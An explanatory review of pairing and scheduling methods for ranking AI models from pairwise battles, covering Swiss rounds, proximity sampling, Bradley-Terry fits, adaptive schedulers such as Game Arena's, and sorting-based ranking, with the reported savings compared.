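A five-round Swiss tournament has 80 matches, the same number as a knockout with extra matches to settle the lower places. The Swiss ranking had fewer inversions than the knockout ranking in 56% of comparisons with the chess ratings, 71% with the tennis ratings and 94% in the most uneven of the theoretical scenarios, so its advantage was smallest when the players were close in strength. The Swiss format had no clear advantage for finding only the winner. *An Analysis of Tournament Structure* (2016) similarly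 finds that with eight entrants and no upsets, a knockout is reliable only for first place, while a round robin ranks everyone but takes more matches.

Sziklai and colleagues found that a full round robin of 32 players, which takes 496 matches, outperformed the knockout formats. A Swiss tournament approaches the same accuracy as organisers add rounds, because after 31 rounds every player has met every other. Repeating the same matches was inefficient, since best-of-three knockout ties tripled the number of matches but cut inversions by less than 8%.

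Seeding from an outside ranking improved the knockout and group formats by up to 10% when the ranking was perfect, but by at most 3% when its errors were as large as those of real chess ratings. AI developers release models with no record of past comparisons, so organisers can't count on good seeds for them.

### HumorRank's adaptive Swiss pairing

AI researchers have used Swiss tournaments to reduce the number of comparisons. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) ranks debating language models this way, with about log₂ M rounds for M entrants. *ArenaRL* (2026) tries the format for ranking several attempts by an AI agent at the same task. For the 427 models on Arena's text board, nine rounds would require about 1,900 of the 90,951 possible pairings. Each pairing would still need many battles, because a single vote is weak evidence of which of two similar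 models is better.

Ajayi and Mitra adapted the format to HumorRank, their contest between nine joke-writing models. Their program sorts the models by a temporary score. It then pairs the highest unpaired model with the opponent closest in score, favouring pairs that have met least often, and repeats this until the round is full. It sends the jokes to a judge model and updates the temporary scores, which it uses only to choose pairings. After the last battle, the program discards these scores and fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the results.

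Ajayi and Mitra could check the shorter schedules against a full round robin on two sets of prompts, 300 news headlines from a shared task called SemEval and 400 more varied prompts from their own Humor Transfer Bench. The published ranks under their main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, give the same totals for both sets:

| Schedule | Pairs per prompt | Battles on the SemEval set | Pairs of models in a different order from the full schedule | Kendall's tau with the full schedule |
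|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full round robin | 36 | 10,800 | – | – |
| Three Swiss rounds | 12 | 3,600 | 3 of 36 | 0.83 |
| Two Swiss rounds | 8 | 2,400 | 5 of 36 | 0.72 |

Ajayi and Mitra report a tau of 0.889 for three rounds on the SemEval set, but the ranks they print differ in the order of three pairs of models, which gives a tau of 0.83. GPT-5 stayed first and the two weakest models stayed eighth and ninth under every schedule. All the changes were between second and seventh place, so the middle of the ranking was again the least stable part.

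With two rounds, some ratings moved much more than their margins of error would suggest. On the full SemEval schedule, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1115 and the specialist model HumorGen-7B scored 1093. On the two-round schedule, Gemini rose to 1190 and HumorGen fell to 950, even though HumorGen won 67% of its battles and Gemini only 45%. HumorGen scored lower because its opponents were much weaker according to the Bradley-Terry fit. Its 95% interval was 1079 to 1109 on the full schedule and 898 to 1008 on the short one, so random variation in the battles is unlikely to explain the drop. The Bradley-Terry formula may predict some pairings badly, and a short schedule gives those errors more weight. The adaptive pairing may also have biased the ratings, which needs to be examined separately.

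Ajayi and Mitra put more emphasis on agreement between their two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, but such agreement is weak evidence that a short schedule works. On the Humor Transfer Bench, both judges produced the same ranking after two rounds, but it differed from the ranking each produced after a full round robin.

Ajayi and Mitra also tested how the method would scale by simulating contests whose results followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Three rounds recovered the order of 1,000 competitors with a tau of 0.90. For 100,000 competitors, tau was 0.73 after three rounds and 0.85 after 17. These results are encouraging for very large pools, but the simulation leaves out the mismatch between formula and judgements that may have caused trouble with nine real models.

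### Inclusion Arena's placement matches and proximity sampling

Inclusion Arena is a live leaderboard that pairs models of similar strength. At random moments during conversations in two apps, it shows users competing answers and asks them to choose. By July 2025, Wang and colleagues had 501,003 usable comparisons from 46,611 users, covering 49 models. More than 98% of the comparisons came from Joyland, an app for chatting with fictional characters, and the rest came from T-Box, an app with tools for everyday tasks.

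New models start with placement matches, a binary search through the ranking that gives only a starting rating. The newcomer plays a set number of battles against the model in the middle of the ranking. If it wins most of them, the search continues in the upper half, and if it loses most, in the lower half. The search stops when the newcomer wins about half its battles or fewer than three candidates remain. On a 427-model board, this would take about 80 or 90 battles at ten per step, while playing every model 40 times would take 17,080.

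After placement, proximity sampling only pairs models whose ratings differ by less than a threshold. The program first picks a model, favouring those that have had few battles with some of their neighbours. It then picks an opponent within the threshold, favouring pairs with fewer past battles. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the data produces the published scores.

Wang and colleagues tested the threshold on 100 simulated models spread over 1,000 Elo points, mixing in some battles from outside the threshold, as would happen in practice. The estimated ratings and their order were most accurate with a threshold of around 150 points. A wider threshold allowed more battles with predictable outcomes, while a narrower one left too few links across the comparison graph. In a related calculation, proximity sampling reduced the total variance of the ratings compared with random pairing, by 37%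 with 10,000 battles and by 32% with a million. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of battles, so a 37% reduction means that proximity sampling needs only about 63% as many battles for the same precision.

The gain was smaller in a replay of 1.09 million real votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 129 models. Proximity sampling matched or beat the site's original schedule only once the threshold reached about 250 points, where it used more than 56% of the votes. To come within about 3 points of the ratings from the full data, it needed 66% of the votes, while the original schedule needed more than 75%, a saving of about one vote in eight. Using real votes limited the test because the program could choose only from battles that had already taken place.

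### Pools whose ratings drift apart

Critics point out that close pairing can split a leaderboard into groups that rarely play each other. Under Elo, if both players have the same K-factor, one gains exactly what the other loses, so battles within a group only move points around inside it. Suppose 20 established models average 1,500 points, and ten weaker newcomers each enter at 1,500 and sink to 1,300. The 2,000 points they lose go to the established models, whose ratings rise by 100 on average although none of them has improved. In another group, where the newcomers are stronger than their starting rating, established models lose points instead, so two identical models in different groups could end up with very different ratings.

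A Bradley-Terry fit avoids this transfer of points, but it still can't compare groups that have had no matches between them. Organisers can fix this by scheduling bridging matches between the groups, spread over several pairs so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual matchup. If the groups overlap in strength, the best bridging matches also pair similar models. If one group is much stronger, the bridging matches will be more predictable, and organisers have to accept that they will learn less from each one.

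Inclusion Arena gets some of its bridges by accident. When a model's server fails, the platform substitutes Qwen2.5-Max, which then meets opponents well outside its usual range. Placement matches have the same effect. Scheduling bridges deliberately would be safer, because server failures may not connect the right models.

### Early mistakes and the order of battles

Close pairing also depends on early ratings, which are noisy. Suppose a newcomer is 100 points stronger than the model in the middle of the ranking, and they play ten placement battles. The newcomer has an 11% chance of losing most of them and being placed in the wrong half of the ranking. It has a further 16% chance of splitting them five to five, which would end the search with a rating 100 points too low.

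Later battles can correct such mistakes. A model with too low a rating wins more often than expected, moves up and meets stronger opponents. If the error is 100 points and the threshold is 150, the model can already be paired with many others of its true strength. Wang and colleagues also avoided relying on early ratings when they launched the platform, by pairing the first ten or so models at random for about two weeks. They turned on proximity sampling only after the ranking had settled.

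The order of battles causes a separate problem if the published ratings come from Elo updates, because recent results count more. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 battles between two models, then shuffled the same results into different orders. When one model won at least 60% of the time, the order made little difference. When the models were nearly equal, either could finish ahead depending on the order, especially with a large K-factor. They recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 shuffles.

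A smaller K doesn't solve the problem by itself. In another simulation by Boubdir and colleagues, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With K = 1, C's average rating over 100 shuffles was higher than B's, 1361 to 1343, because B had lost points to A and the small updates hadn't passed enough of that loss on to C. With K = 16, B came out ahead, 1341 to 1333. Some of the instability they report comes from too little data rather than from Elo. A 51% win rate corresponds to a lead of 7 points, but the standard error after 1,000 direct battles is 11, so no method could reliably order two such models from that many battles.

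When Ajayi and Mitra shuffled the order of the battles in their own data, with K set to 32, the standard deviation of a model's final Elo rating was about 30 points on average. They consider this small compared with the differences of more than 200 points across their leaderboard, but Gemini and HumorGen were only 22 points apart on the full SemEval schedule.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the results at the end removes the effect of the order in which battles took place. Arena previously handled this by shuffling its battles 1,000 times. When it switched to the final fit, the average ratings and the ranking hardly changed, but the margins of error became more accurate. Organisers can therefore use Elo, Glicko or temporary Swiss scores to choose the next battle, and base the published ranking on the final fit.

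However, the refit makes the ranking depend more on the Bradley-Terry formula. Under close pairing, almost every model wins about half its battles, so raw win rates barely separate the models, and the formula has to be used to estimate how the strongest would do against the weakest. To look for departures from a single scale, Wang and colleagues fitted a more flexible model with two numbers per competitor. Their own randomly paired data came close to a single scale, while Chatbot Arena's data showed more signs of cycles. Nearly all of Inclusion Arena's votes come from one character-chat app, so the same may not hold for coding or translation. To check the formula between models far apart in strength, organisers have to schedule some battles between strong and weak models, even though most of the results will be predictable.

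## The case for letting uncertainty choose the next pair

The order of two models 30 Elo points apart can be settled after thousands of battles between them, while a new model's rating after six battles may be 200 points too high or too low. Pairing models of similar strength relies mainly on the size of the rating gap. Some researchers also consider how uncertain the gap is, and choose the pair whose next battle should most reduce uncertainty about the ranking.

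The number of battles a pair needs depends on how far apart the two models are. To be about 98% confident which is stronger, organisers need a measured gap of about two standard errors. That takes about 10 direct battles if the models are really 400 points apart, 55 at 100 points, about 320 at 40 points, and about 5,100 at 10 points. A uniform schedule with 40 battles per pair gives the 400-point pair four times as many as it needs and the other three too few.

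### Designs that depend on the answer

The idea comes from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements are most useful. One common goal is D-optimality, which concerns the joint margin of error of the estimated strengths. This margin forms a region around the estimates, and a D-optimal design makes the region's volume as small as possible for a fixed number of battles. The designer does this by choosing each pair's share of the battles to maximise the determinant of the information matrix, a table that adds up the p(1 − p) contributions of all the battles.

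With three models, the determinant is

xy + xz + yz,

where x, y and z stand for the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C, and each equals the pair's share of the battles times its p(1 − p). If the models are equally strong, equal shares give the highest value. Now suppose A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 points above C. Equal shares give 0.0071, but splitting the battles between A–B and B–C alone gives 0.0083, so the best design never pairs A with C. For three evenly spaced models, this happens once neighbours are more than about 184 points apart.

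*Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) represents optimal designs as weighted comparison graphs in which some pairs have no link. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) describes the practical difficulty that the best design depends on the strengths the experiment is supposed to measure. Organisers can get around this by running some battles, estimating the strengths, using the estimates to choose the next battles, and repeating.

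Glickman and Jensen (2005), in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, built a Bayesian version for tournaments. They start with a probability distribution over the players' strengths and look for the pairings whose results are expected to change it most. They measure the change by Kullback-Leibler information, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. An algorithm from graph theory then finds the best set of pairings. This method outperformed Swiss and random pairing in longer chess tournaments.

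For one extra battle, D-optimality and expected information gain lead to nearly the same calculation. If V is the current variance of the gap between two models, in units of log-strength, a battle between them gains about

½ ln(1 + p(1 − p)V).

The factor p(1 − p) favours close pairs, as in the previous approach, and V favours pairs whose gap is poorly known. Researchers in education use the same principle to reduce the number of essays that examiners compare. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) credits Alastair Pollitt with first proposing it in education. Pollitt claimed that it needs fewer judgements than random pairing to reach the same reliability. In *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement* (2020), Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma developed an algorithm that picks the most informative comparisons while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates.

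However, the formula favours battles that make the strength estimates more precise, even if they do little to settle the order. Suppose two models have the same estimated score, with a standard error of 10 points on the gap, while two others are 300 points apart with a standard error of 60. The formula gives a battle between the second two about 18 times the priority, because their gap is measured less precisely. But that gap is five standard errors, so their order is almost certain, while the level pair could equally well be in either order. The second pair is the better choice for accurate scores, but organisers who only want the right order should choose the first.

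### Chatbot Arena's sampling rule

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues published a rule for choosing pairs on Chatbot Arena that aimed at an accurate win matrix. The probability of drawing pair a for the next battle was proportional to

√(S(a)/n(a)) − √(S(a)/(n(a) + 1)),

where n(a) is the number of battles the pair has had and S(a) is the estimated variance for that pair. The first term is the standard error of the pair's estimated win rate now, and the second is what it would be after one more battle. The difference is therefore the expected gain in precision.

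The gain shrinks quickly as a pair accumulates battles. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 battles is about eight times as likely to come up next as one with 400. Every pair keeps some chance of selection. The analysis requires this because Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's selection probability. The weights are meant to produce the scores that sampling all pairs equally would give. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that without them, frequently sampled pairs have more influence whenever the Bradley-Terry formula is only approximately right.

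To test the rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted strengths to 213,576 real votes, then simulated new votes from those strengths.

| Goal | Battles with the adaptive rule | Battles with random pairs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win matrix to a precision of 0.2 | 4,400 | 6,800 | 35% |
| Bradley-Terry scores to a precision of 0.3 | 16,400 | 17,200 | 5% |

A precision of 0.3 in log-strength is about 52 Elo points. The rule helped the win matrix much more than the scores because each cell depends only on its own pair's battles, so extra battles for a poorly measured pair improve its cell directly. The scores combine information from the whole comparison graph, and random pairing spreads battles widely across it. This layout is close to the best one for estimating scores when models don't differ too much in strength, so an adaptive rule can improve the scores only slightly.

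This describes the 2024 design. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which copies Chatbot Arena's approach in its own experiment, describes the site as showing models more often if they have high scores or high uncertainty. Showing high scorers more often gives visitors better answers and makes the top of the ranking more precise, but it also gives some developers' models more battles than others.

### How the Game Arena scheduler works

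Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran ten models through a round robin on Game Arena, and wanted a future scheduler to give more battles to unsettled pairs. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheduler that Google DeepMind and Kaggle have since put into use. The scheduler handles each of ten games separately, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word-association game for teams.

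The organisers set a target number of battles for each pair of models in each playing order. The target is 20 in most games, 40 in Four in a Row and Bargaining, and 100 in poker, where one battle is a session of 100 hands. The scheduler can lower these targets but not raise them, so two models can play at most 40 chess battles or 200 poker battles across both orders.

About every four minutes, the program fits a Bradley-Terry model to the finished battles in a game, counting a draw as half a win. A small penalty pulls all strengths towards zero, which keeps the fit finite even if one model has won every battle. For each pair that has met, the program then calculates its confidence in the order:

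q = Φ(|d| / √V).

Here d is the fitted gap, V is its variance, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard errors into a probability. The confidence is 0.5 when two models have identical fitted strengths and 0.977 when the gap is two standard errors. The variance depends on the whole comparison graph, so results against shared opponents also raise the confidence.

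The program doesn't change the target until the confidence, q, exceeds 0.95. Above that, it calculates x = (q − 0.95)/0.05 and multiplies the target by 1 − x³, rounding down. At a confidence of 0.98, x is 0.6 and the multiplier is 0.784, so a target of 100 battles becomes 78.

| Confidence in the order | Gap in standard errors | Battles left from a target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or less | up to 1.64 | 100 |
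| 0.96 | 1.75 | 99 |
| 0.97 | 1.88 | 93 |
| 0.98 | 2.05 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 48 |
| 1.00 | – | 0 |

If the pair has already played 60 battles and its target is now 78, the program schedules 18 more. If it has played 78 or more, the program schedules none. Because of the cube, the target falls slightly just above the threshold and steeply near certainty. A target that starts at 20 falls to a single battle in each order only when the pair is about 2.9 standard errors apart. The target rises again if later results reduce the confidence.

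The program schedules each pair in both orders with the same random seed to balance position and luck, as in the earlier round robin. If only one of the two battles has taken place, it keeps the other in the queue even if the pair has since reached its reduced target.

When a new model arrives, the program schedules it against every available model in both orders. A pair with no previous battles has a confidence of 0.5 regardless of the two models' ratings, so the new model starts with the full target against every opponent. In lopsided pairings, the target then drops after a few battles. Every pair of available models therefore gets at least a few battles, unlike in the three-model D-optimal design above, and the comparison graph has none of the missing links that Arena had in 2023.

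### Giving each game equal weight

The scheduler produces very different numbers of battles in different games. By November 2026, there were 29,932 in poker and 8,838 in chess, mainly because poker is noisier and has a higher target. If the team pooled them, poker would count more than three times as much as chess in the overall ranking.

For the combined leaderboard, Plomecka and colleagues therefore weight each battle by one divided by the number of battles in its game. They fit a single Bradley-Terry model to the weighted results, so chess as a whole counts as much as poker. The scheduler can then add battles to a noisy game without giving that game more influence.

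Weighting every game equally is still a choice, and because six of the ten games are board games, it gives a model that plans well on a grid more chances to score than one that bargains well. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the games, including equal weight for each category of game. The resulting rankings had a Kendall's tau of between 0.92 and 0.95 with the published order, and at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five. Under the published weights, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points, 63 more than Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon had the fewest battles of the 39 models, 3,739, partly because it had joined only recently.

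### What the scheduler saved

The 39 models played 147,015 battles. Playing every pair to its full target would have taken 384,200, so the scheduler saved 61.7% of the battles and cut the cost of running the models from $3.8 million to $1.4 million. The 384,200 figure excludes pairs that never played because one model was retired before the other was added.

The savings varied between games:

| Game | Full target per pair | Average battles per pair | Elo gap between top and bottom model | Saving |
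|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | 80 | 21.8 | 995 | 72.7% |
| Chess | 40 | 12.4 | 1,648 | 68.9% |
| Poker | 200 | 79.2 | 439 | 60.4% |
| Dots and Boxes | 40 | 16.9 | 907 | 57.7% |
| Dark Hex | 40 | 17.3 | 544 | 56.7% |
| Bargaining | 80 | 39.6 | 317 | 50.5% |

Chess had the same target as Dots and Boxes, but the models differed much more in strength at chess, so more pairs settled early. Four in a Row had a similar spread of strengths to Dots and Boxes but twice the target, which left more battles to save. Across all the games, pairs within 40 points of each other used 95.6% of their full target, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

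The scheduler also reduced the number of battles needed to add models. The first release had 23 models, and 16 more arrived later. Adding them took 81,636 battles instead of 223,160, or 63.4% fewer. Fifteen of the original models hadn't changed, and the scheduler scheduled only 2,081 further battles among them. Only two of their 105 pairs changed order between the releases.

The other eight original models had to start again because the team updated the software that connects them to the games. Their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points, while the typical margin of error on the leaderboard is about 7 points. For these models, the connecting software mattered far more than any remaining uncertainty from the schedule.

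### Tests against complete tournaments

The live savings don't show whether the shorter schedule produces the right order, because nobody knows how the skipped battles would have ended. Plomecka and colleagues could check this for chess because they had records from an earlier round robin of 18 models, in which every pair had played 40 times, for a total of 6,120 battles. They ran the scheduler on these records, giving it the next recorded result for each pair it selected, and repeated this with the results in 200 random orders.

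The scheduler stopped after 1,462 battles on average, a saving of 76.1%. The comparison with a uniform schedule of the same length is more informative:

| | Scheduler | Uniform schedule, same number of battles |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau with the full tournament | 0.978 | 0.959 |
| Pairs in a different order from the full tournament | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Pairs within 40 points placed in the same order | 75.2% | 61.1% |
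| Runs with the same top five | 100% | 54.5% |
| Typical error in the ratings | 36.2 points | 34.1 points |

The uniform schedule needed about 60% of the tournament, or roughly 3,700 battles, to reach the same tau. The scheduler was slightly worse at reproducing the ratings themselves. It also put the full tournament's runner-up first in 77.5% of runs, compared with 47.0% for the uniform schedule. This is weak evidence of a mistake, because the top two were only 6.7 points apart in the full tournament, with a 95% interval from −62 to +67.

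The replay probably overstates the scheduler's advantage, though. The scheduler played the closest pairs up to the full 40 battles, so for those pairs it used the same results as the tournament it was trying to match. The uniform schedule used only nine or ten of those 40 results. Some of the scheduler's advantage may come from reproducing the tournament's random errors.

Simulations avoid this problem because the true order is known. Plomecka and colleagues simulated models whose strengths had a standard deviation of 220 Elo points and set a full target of 40 battles per pair.

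| Models | Battles, full round robin | Battles, scheduler | Tau with true order, full round robin | Tau with true order, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,800 | 691 | 0.943 | 0.924 |
| 30 | 17,400 | 4,969 | 0.963 | 0.947 |
| 50 | 49,000 | 11,625 | 0.973 | 0.953 |

The full round robin was slightly more accurate than the scheduler for every pool size. With 50 models, it put 98.6% of pairs in the right order and the scheduler 97.7%, so the scheduler made about 70% more mistakes, with 76% fewer battles. At equal budgets, the scheduler did better than the uniform schedule, but by less than in the chess replay. With 30 models, its tau was 0.947 and the uniform schedule's was 0.933, which means it put about a fifth fewer pairs in the wrong order. In the replay, it nearly halved the number of pairs in the wrong order.

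The simulated savings grew with the pool, from 62% for 10 models to 76% for 50, because each additional shared opponent improves the estimate of the gap between two models. In live use, the savings barely grew, from 60.3% with 23 models to 61.7% with 39. Part of the difference may come from delays, since the live program schedules new battles before earlier ones have finished. When Plomecka and colleagues updated the confidence less often in the chess replay, the saving fell from 76% to 68%. The simulations also drew every result from a Bradley-Terry formula, which in one version allowed for draws and seat advantage, so they can't show what happens when real models' results don't fit the formula.

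### Rules of thumb and a counting error

Plomecka and colleagues say that the cubic rule and the targets are practical choices, not results of a formal design or a calculation of how many battles the ranking needs. They also describe the confidence as a scheduling signal that may not be accurate as a probability. In their simulations it was conservative, and the fitted order was right 99.87% of the time when the confidence was above 0.95.

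The two team games exposed a mistake in the program. Each side has two players, both run by the same model, and the program recorded a result for every pair of opposing players. It therefore counted each battle as four independent results, which roughly halved the apparent standard error. Suppose a gap is really 1.2 standard errors, which gives a confidence of 0.88 and leaves the target unchanged. The program would calculate 2.4 standard errors and a confidence of 0.99, and would cut a target of 20 to 8.

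In simulations of the word game, the error raised the saving from 69% to 80%. Among pairs with a confidence of at least 0.95, it also raised the share ordered wrongly from 0.26% to 1.68%. The error did not affect the eight games without teams, which had a combined saving of 61.9%. If every pair in the team games had played to its full target, the saving across all ten games would have been 53.3%. Plomecka and colleagues estimate that a correct count would have saved about 59%. The published ratings count each team battle once, so the error affected which battles took place but not how the leaderboard weighted them.

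The scheduler also works within each game and can't move money between games. Poker accounted for a fifth of the battles but 72.5% of the cost, because a single poker battle involves hundreds of decisions. A scheduler that considered cost could run ten more chess battles instead of one more poker session. That might improve the combined ranking more, but it might not, since poker tests different abilities. The team leaves scheduling across games to future work.

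Any such rule needs a limit on the number of comparisons per pair. Two identical models never reach a settled order, so a scheduler that chose pairs only by uncertainty would keep pairing them until the budget ran out. The Game Arena target stops this after 40 chess battles and leaves the two models close to a tie.

The scheduler stops early on lopsided pairs. In the chess replay, pairs of models more than 400 points apart played only 2.4 games on average. That many games is enough if the Bradley-Terry formula holds, but too few to check whether it does. The combined leaderboard further assumes that one strength per model can summarise ten different games, which Plomecka and colleagues also list as a limitation.

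### Why one study saves 5% and another 62%

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, report a still larger saving. Their method compares two models until the evidence favours one of them, and feeds the winners to a sorting algorithm. It used about 7% to 22% of the votes in three existing datasets. The reported savings are hard to compare because the tests had different goals and baselines:

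| Test | Goal | Baseline | Battles saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, simulation | Precise scores | Random pairs, same precision | 5% |
| Chatbot Arena, simulation | Precise win matrix | Random pairs, same precision | 35% |
| Inclusion Arena, calculation | Precise scores | Random pairs, same precision | 37% |
| Inclusion Arena, replay of real votes | Scores close to those from all votes | The site's own schedule | about 12% |
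| Game Arena, live | Confident order | Full target for every pair | 62% |
| Game Arena, chess replay | Confident order | Full round robin | 76% |
| Game Arena, chess replay | Agreement with the full order | Uniform schedule, same tau | about 60% |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, replay | Order from sorting | All votes in the dataset | 78% to 93% |

Part of the difference comes from the baselines. The 5% figure compares two schedules that reach the same precision, while the 62% figure compares the battles played with a limit that the organisers chose. If they had set the chess target at 80 battles per pair instead of 40, lopsided pairs would still have stopped after a few battles, and the reported saving would have been higher without any improvement in the scheduler. A dataset's total number of votes is an equally arbitrary limit.

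Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) propose a fairer test in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, which tracks the error in the ranking after every battle and averages it over the whole run. The error measure can cover the full ranking or focus on finding the top few models. Elo ratings fitted to uniformly random pairs did consistently well on this measure, on both artificial data and scores from AI systems playing Atari games. Random pairing with a good fit is therefore a serious competitor to choosing pairs by uncertainty, which the paper did not test.

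How much a scheduler saves depends at least as much on the goal as on the baseline. In the chess replay, which compares the scheduler with a uniform schedule on the same battles, the uniform schedule needed 2.5 times as many battles to order the models. But its ratings were slightly more accurate at the same budget, so the scheduler saved nothing on ratings. The results differ because a battle between two models whose order is already clear still improves their scores but can't improve their order. Most of the apparent conflict between the 5% and the 62% appears in this one test.

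Choosing prompts raises a similar problem. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried a method that favours prompts where voters' preference is most uncertain. Depending on the dataset, it needed fewer votes than random selection in only 12% to 38% of trials. If voters split evenly on a prompt, the next vote is very hard to predict, but it reveals little about which model is better overall.

The spread of strengths also limits the savings. If all models were equally strong, the scheduler could confidently order almost no pairs and would play nearly every battle up to the target. The 356-point gap between the leader and the old Llama 3 model on Arena's text board is much closer to the range in Bargaining, where the scheduler saved 50.5%, than to the 1,648-point range in chess. Arena's larger pool would provide more shared opponents, but its developers mostly care about the top of the board, where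 models are only a few points apart.

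## The case for sorting models without rating them

A buyer choosing between two models may only need to know which is better, not how many Elo points separate them. Some researchers therefore treat ranking as a sorting problem. They run each comparison until it has a winner and give the results to a sorting algorithm. They do not estimate how strong each model is.

If comparisons never gave a wrong answer, merge sort, a standard method, could order the 427 models on Arena's text board with at most 3,332 comparisons out of 90,951 possible pairs. It needs so few because once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, nobody has to compare A with C.

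With real voters, comparing two models takes a series of battles, and the result can still be wrong. The case for sorting therefore depends on how many battles each comparison needs and how much a wrong result harms the ranking.

### Active ranking by average win rate

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, drop the Bradley-Terry strengths but keep one number per model, its average win rate. In each round, every model whose place is still open meets an opponent drawn at random from all the others. After t rounds, the program puts an interval around each model's share of wins, extending on either side by

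√( ln(125 n ln(1.12t) / δ) / t ),

where n is the number of models and δ is the permitted chance of any mistake in the result. When a model's share of wins is at least four of these half-widths clear of the models across a boundary, the program fixes its group and schedules no more rounds for it. The organisers choose the boundaries. A single boundary after fifth place gives a top five, and a boundary after every place gives a full ranking.

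The number of battles a model needs is proportional to one over the squared gap between its average win rate and that of the nearest model across a boundary. In the worked example, models A to D had average win rates of 73.8%, 67.1%, 43.3% and 15.8%. A and B are 6.7 percentage points apart, so each needs about 225 units of battles (1/0.067²), while C needs about 18 and D about 13. A full ranking therefore takes about 481 units, nearly all of them for A and B. A uniform schedule would have to give all four models 225 units each, or 900 in total. Finding the top two without ordering them takes only about 50 units, because only the boundary between B and C matters.

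This guarantee holds for any win matrix. If the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula, battles between A and B also provide information about A and C. Heckel and colleagues prove that an algorithm designed to use the formula can reduce the number of battles by at most a logarithmic factor, provided no win rate is close to 0 or 1. Relying on the formula also carries a risk. In simulations with ten items, they replaced some Bradley-Terry win probabilities with random numbers. Two competing methods that rely on such structure began to fail often, while their own method stayed accurate.

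The exception is a contest with near-certain results. If the better model always wins, sorting n models takes on the order of n log n comparisons, while their method takes n² log n. Results are near-certain on some AI leaderboards but not on others. Arena's leader should beat the old Llama 3 model about 89% of the time, while the top model in Game Arena's chess contest should beat the bottom one more than 99.9% of the time.

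The theory also leaves out constants, which are large here. With ten models, a permitted error of 5% and 1,000 battles per model, the program would need a gap of 44 percentage points between two models' average win rates to separate them. Heckel and colleagues call their constants conservative and tested smaller ones, which would lower this gap to about 8 points.

### Sorting when votes can be wrong

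Quicksort, another standard method, picks one item at random as a pivot and compares every other item with it. Winners go above the pivot and losers below, and the program then sorts each group the same way. *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) studies quicksort when each comparison is a single vote that follows the Bradley-Terry model.

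Suppose eight models, numbered from 1 (the strongest) to 8, are sorted with model 5 as the first pivot, and model 1 loses to it by bad luck. Model 1 joins 6, 7 and 8 in the lower group, and even if every later comparison is correct, the final order is 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6, 7, 8. One wrong comparison has moved model 1 down four places and four other models up one place each, a total displacement of eight. Maystre and Grossglauser prove that the total displacement is never more than twice the sum, over all wrong comparisons, of the distance in rank between the two items. In this example, that limit is also eight.

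Large mistakes of this kind are rare under the Bradley-Terry model, because a strong system seldom loses to a much weaker one. If the systems' strengths are evenly spaced on average, the total displacement after one sort grows only in proportion to the number of systems. No method that compares each pair at most once can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

A single sort is still a poor way to order closely matched models. Maystre and Grossglauser use a theorem by Nir Ailon, which shows that quicksort places one item above another with exactly the probability that the first would win a single vote against the second, even if the sort never compares the two directly. Two models 10 Elo points apart would therefore finish in the right order only 51.4% of the time.

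Maystre and Grossglauser therefore recommend sorting repeatedly until the budget runs out, then discarding the sorted lists and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. This method produces ratings and uses sorting only as an adaptive schedule. They tested it on preferences among 100 kinds of sushi. Once the first sort had finished, after slightly fewer than 1,000 comparisons, the method was as accurate as those that choose each pair for its expected information. Choosing 10,000 pairs took a fraction of a second instead of several hours. In a larger test with 6,120 animated images and simulated votes, merge sort needed about half as many comparisons as random pairing to reach the same accuracy.

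Another remedy is to repeat each comparison until its winner is fairly clear. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that stops a comparison early when one model is well ahead. Otherwise, it names the leader after a fixed number of battles, so that two nearly identical models don't hold up the whole sort. The limit is 738 battles if the organisers accept a 5% chance of error and don't mind mistakes between models whose win rate is within 5 percentage points of even. Narrowing that margin to 1 point raises the limit to about 18,400.

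Sorting still needs many battles to separate closely matched models, though. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, prove that any method that guarantees the exact order needs a number of battles for each model that grows as the inverse square of the gap between 50% and its win rate against its closest neighbour. The pairs that sorting skips are mostly far apart in strength, and an adaptive schedule such as Game Arena's already runs few battles between those.

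The guarantees also assume that an order exists. Ren and colleagues require a single order that agrees with the majority in every pair. Falahatgar and colleagues also require that if A ranks above B and B above C, A's lead over C is at least as large as A's lead over B and B's lead over C, but no larger than the sum of the two. They cite earlier proofs that without any such constraint, ranking n models or even finding the best one takes on the order of n² comparisons.

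If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, quicksort does not detect the cycle. With B as the pivot, it returns A, B, C and never compares A with C. With A as the pivot, it returns C, A, B. Even without a cycle, sorting and active ranking can target different rankings. In the worked example, a sort based on the direct votes would put B first, while ranking by average win rate puts A first.

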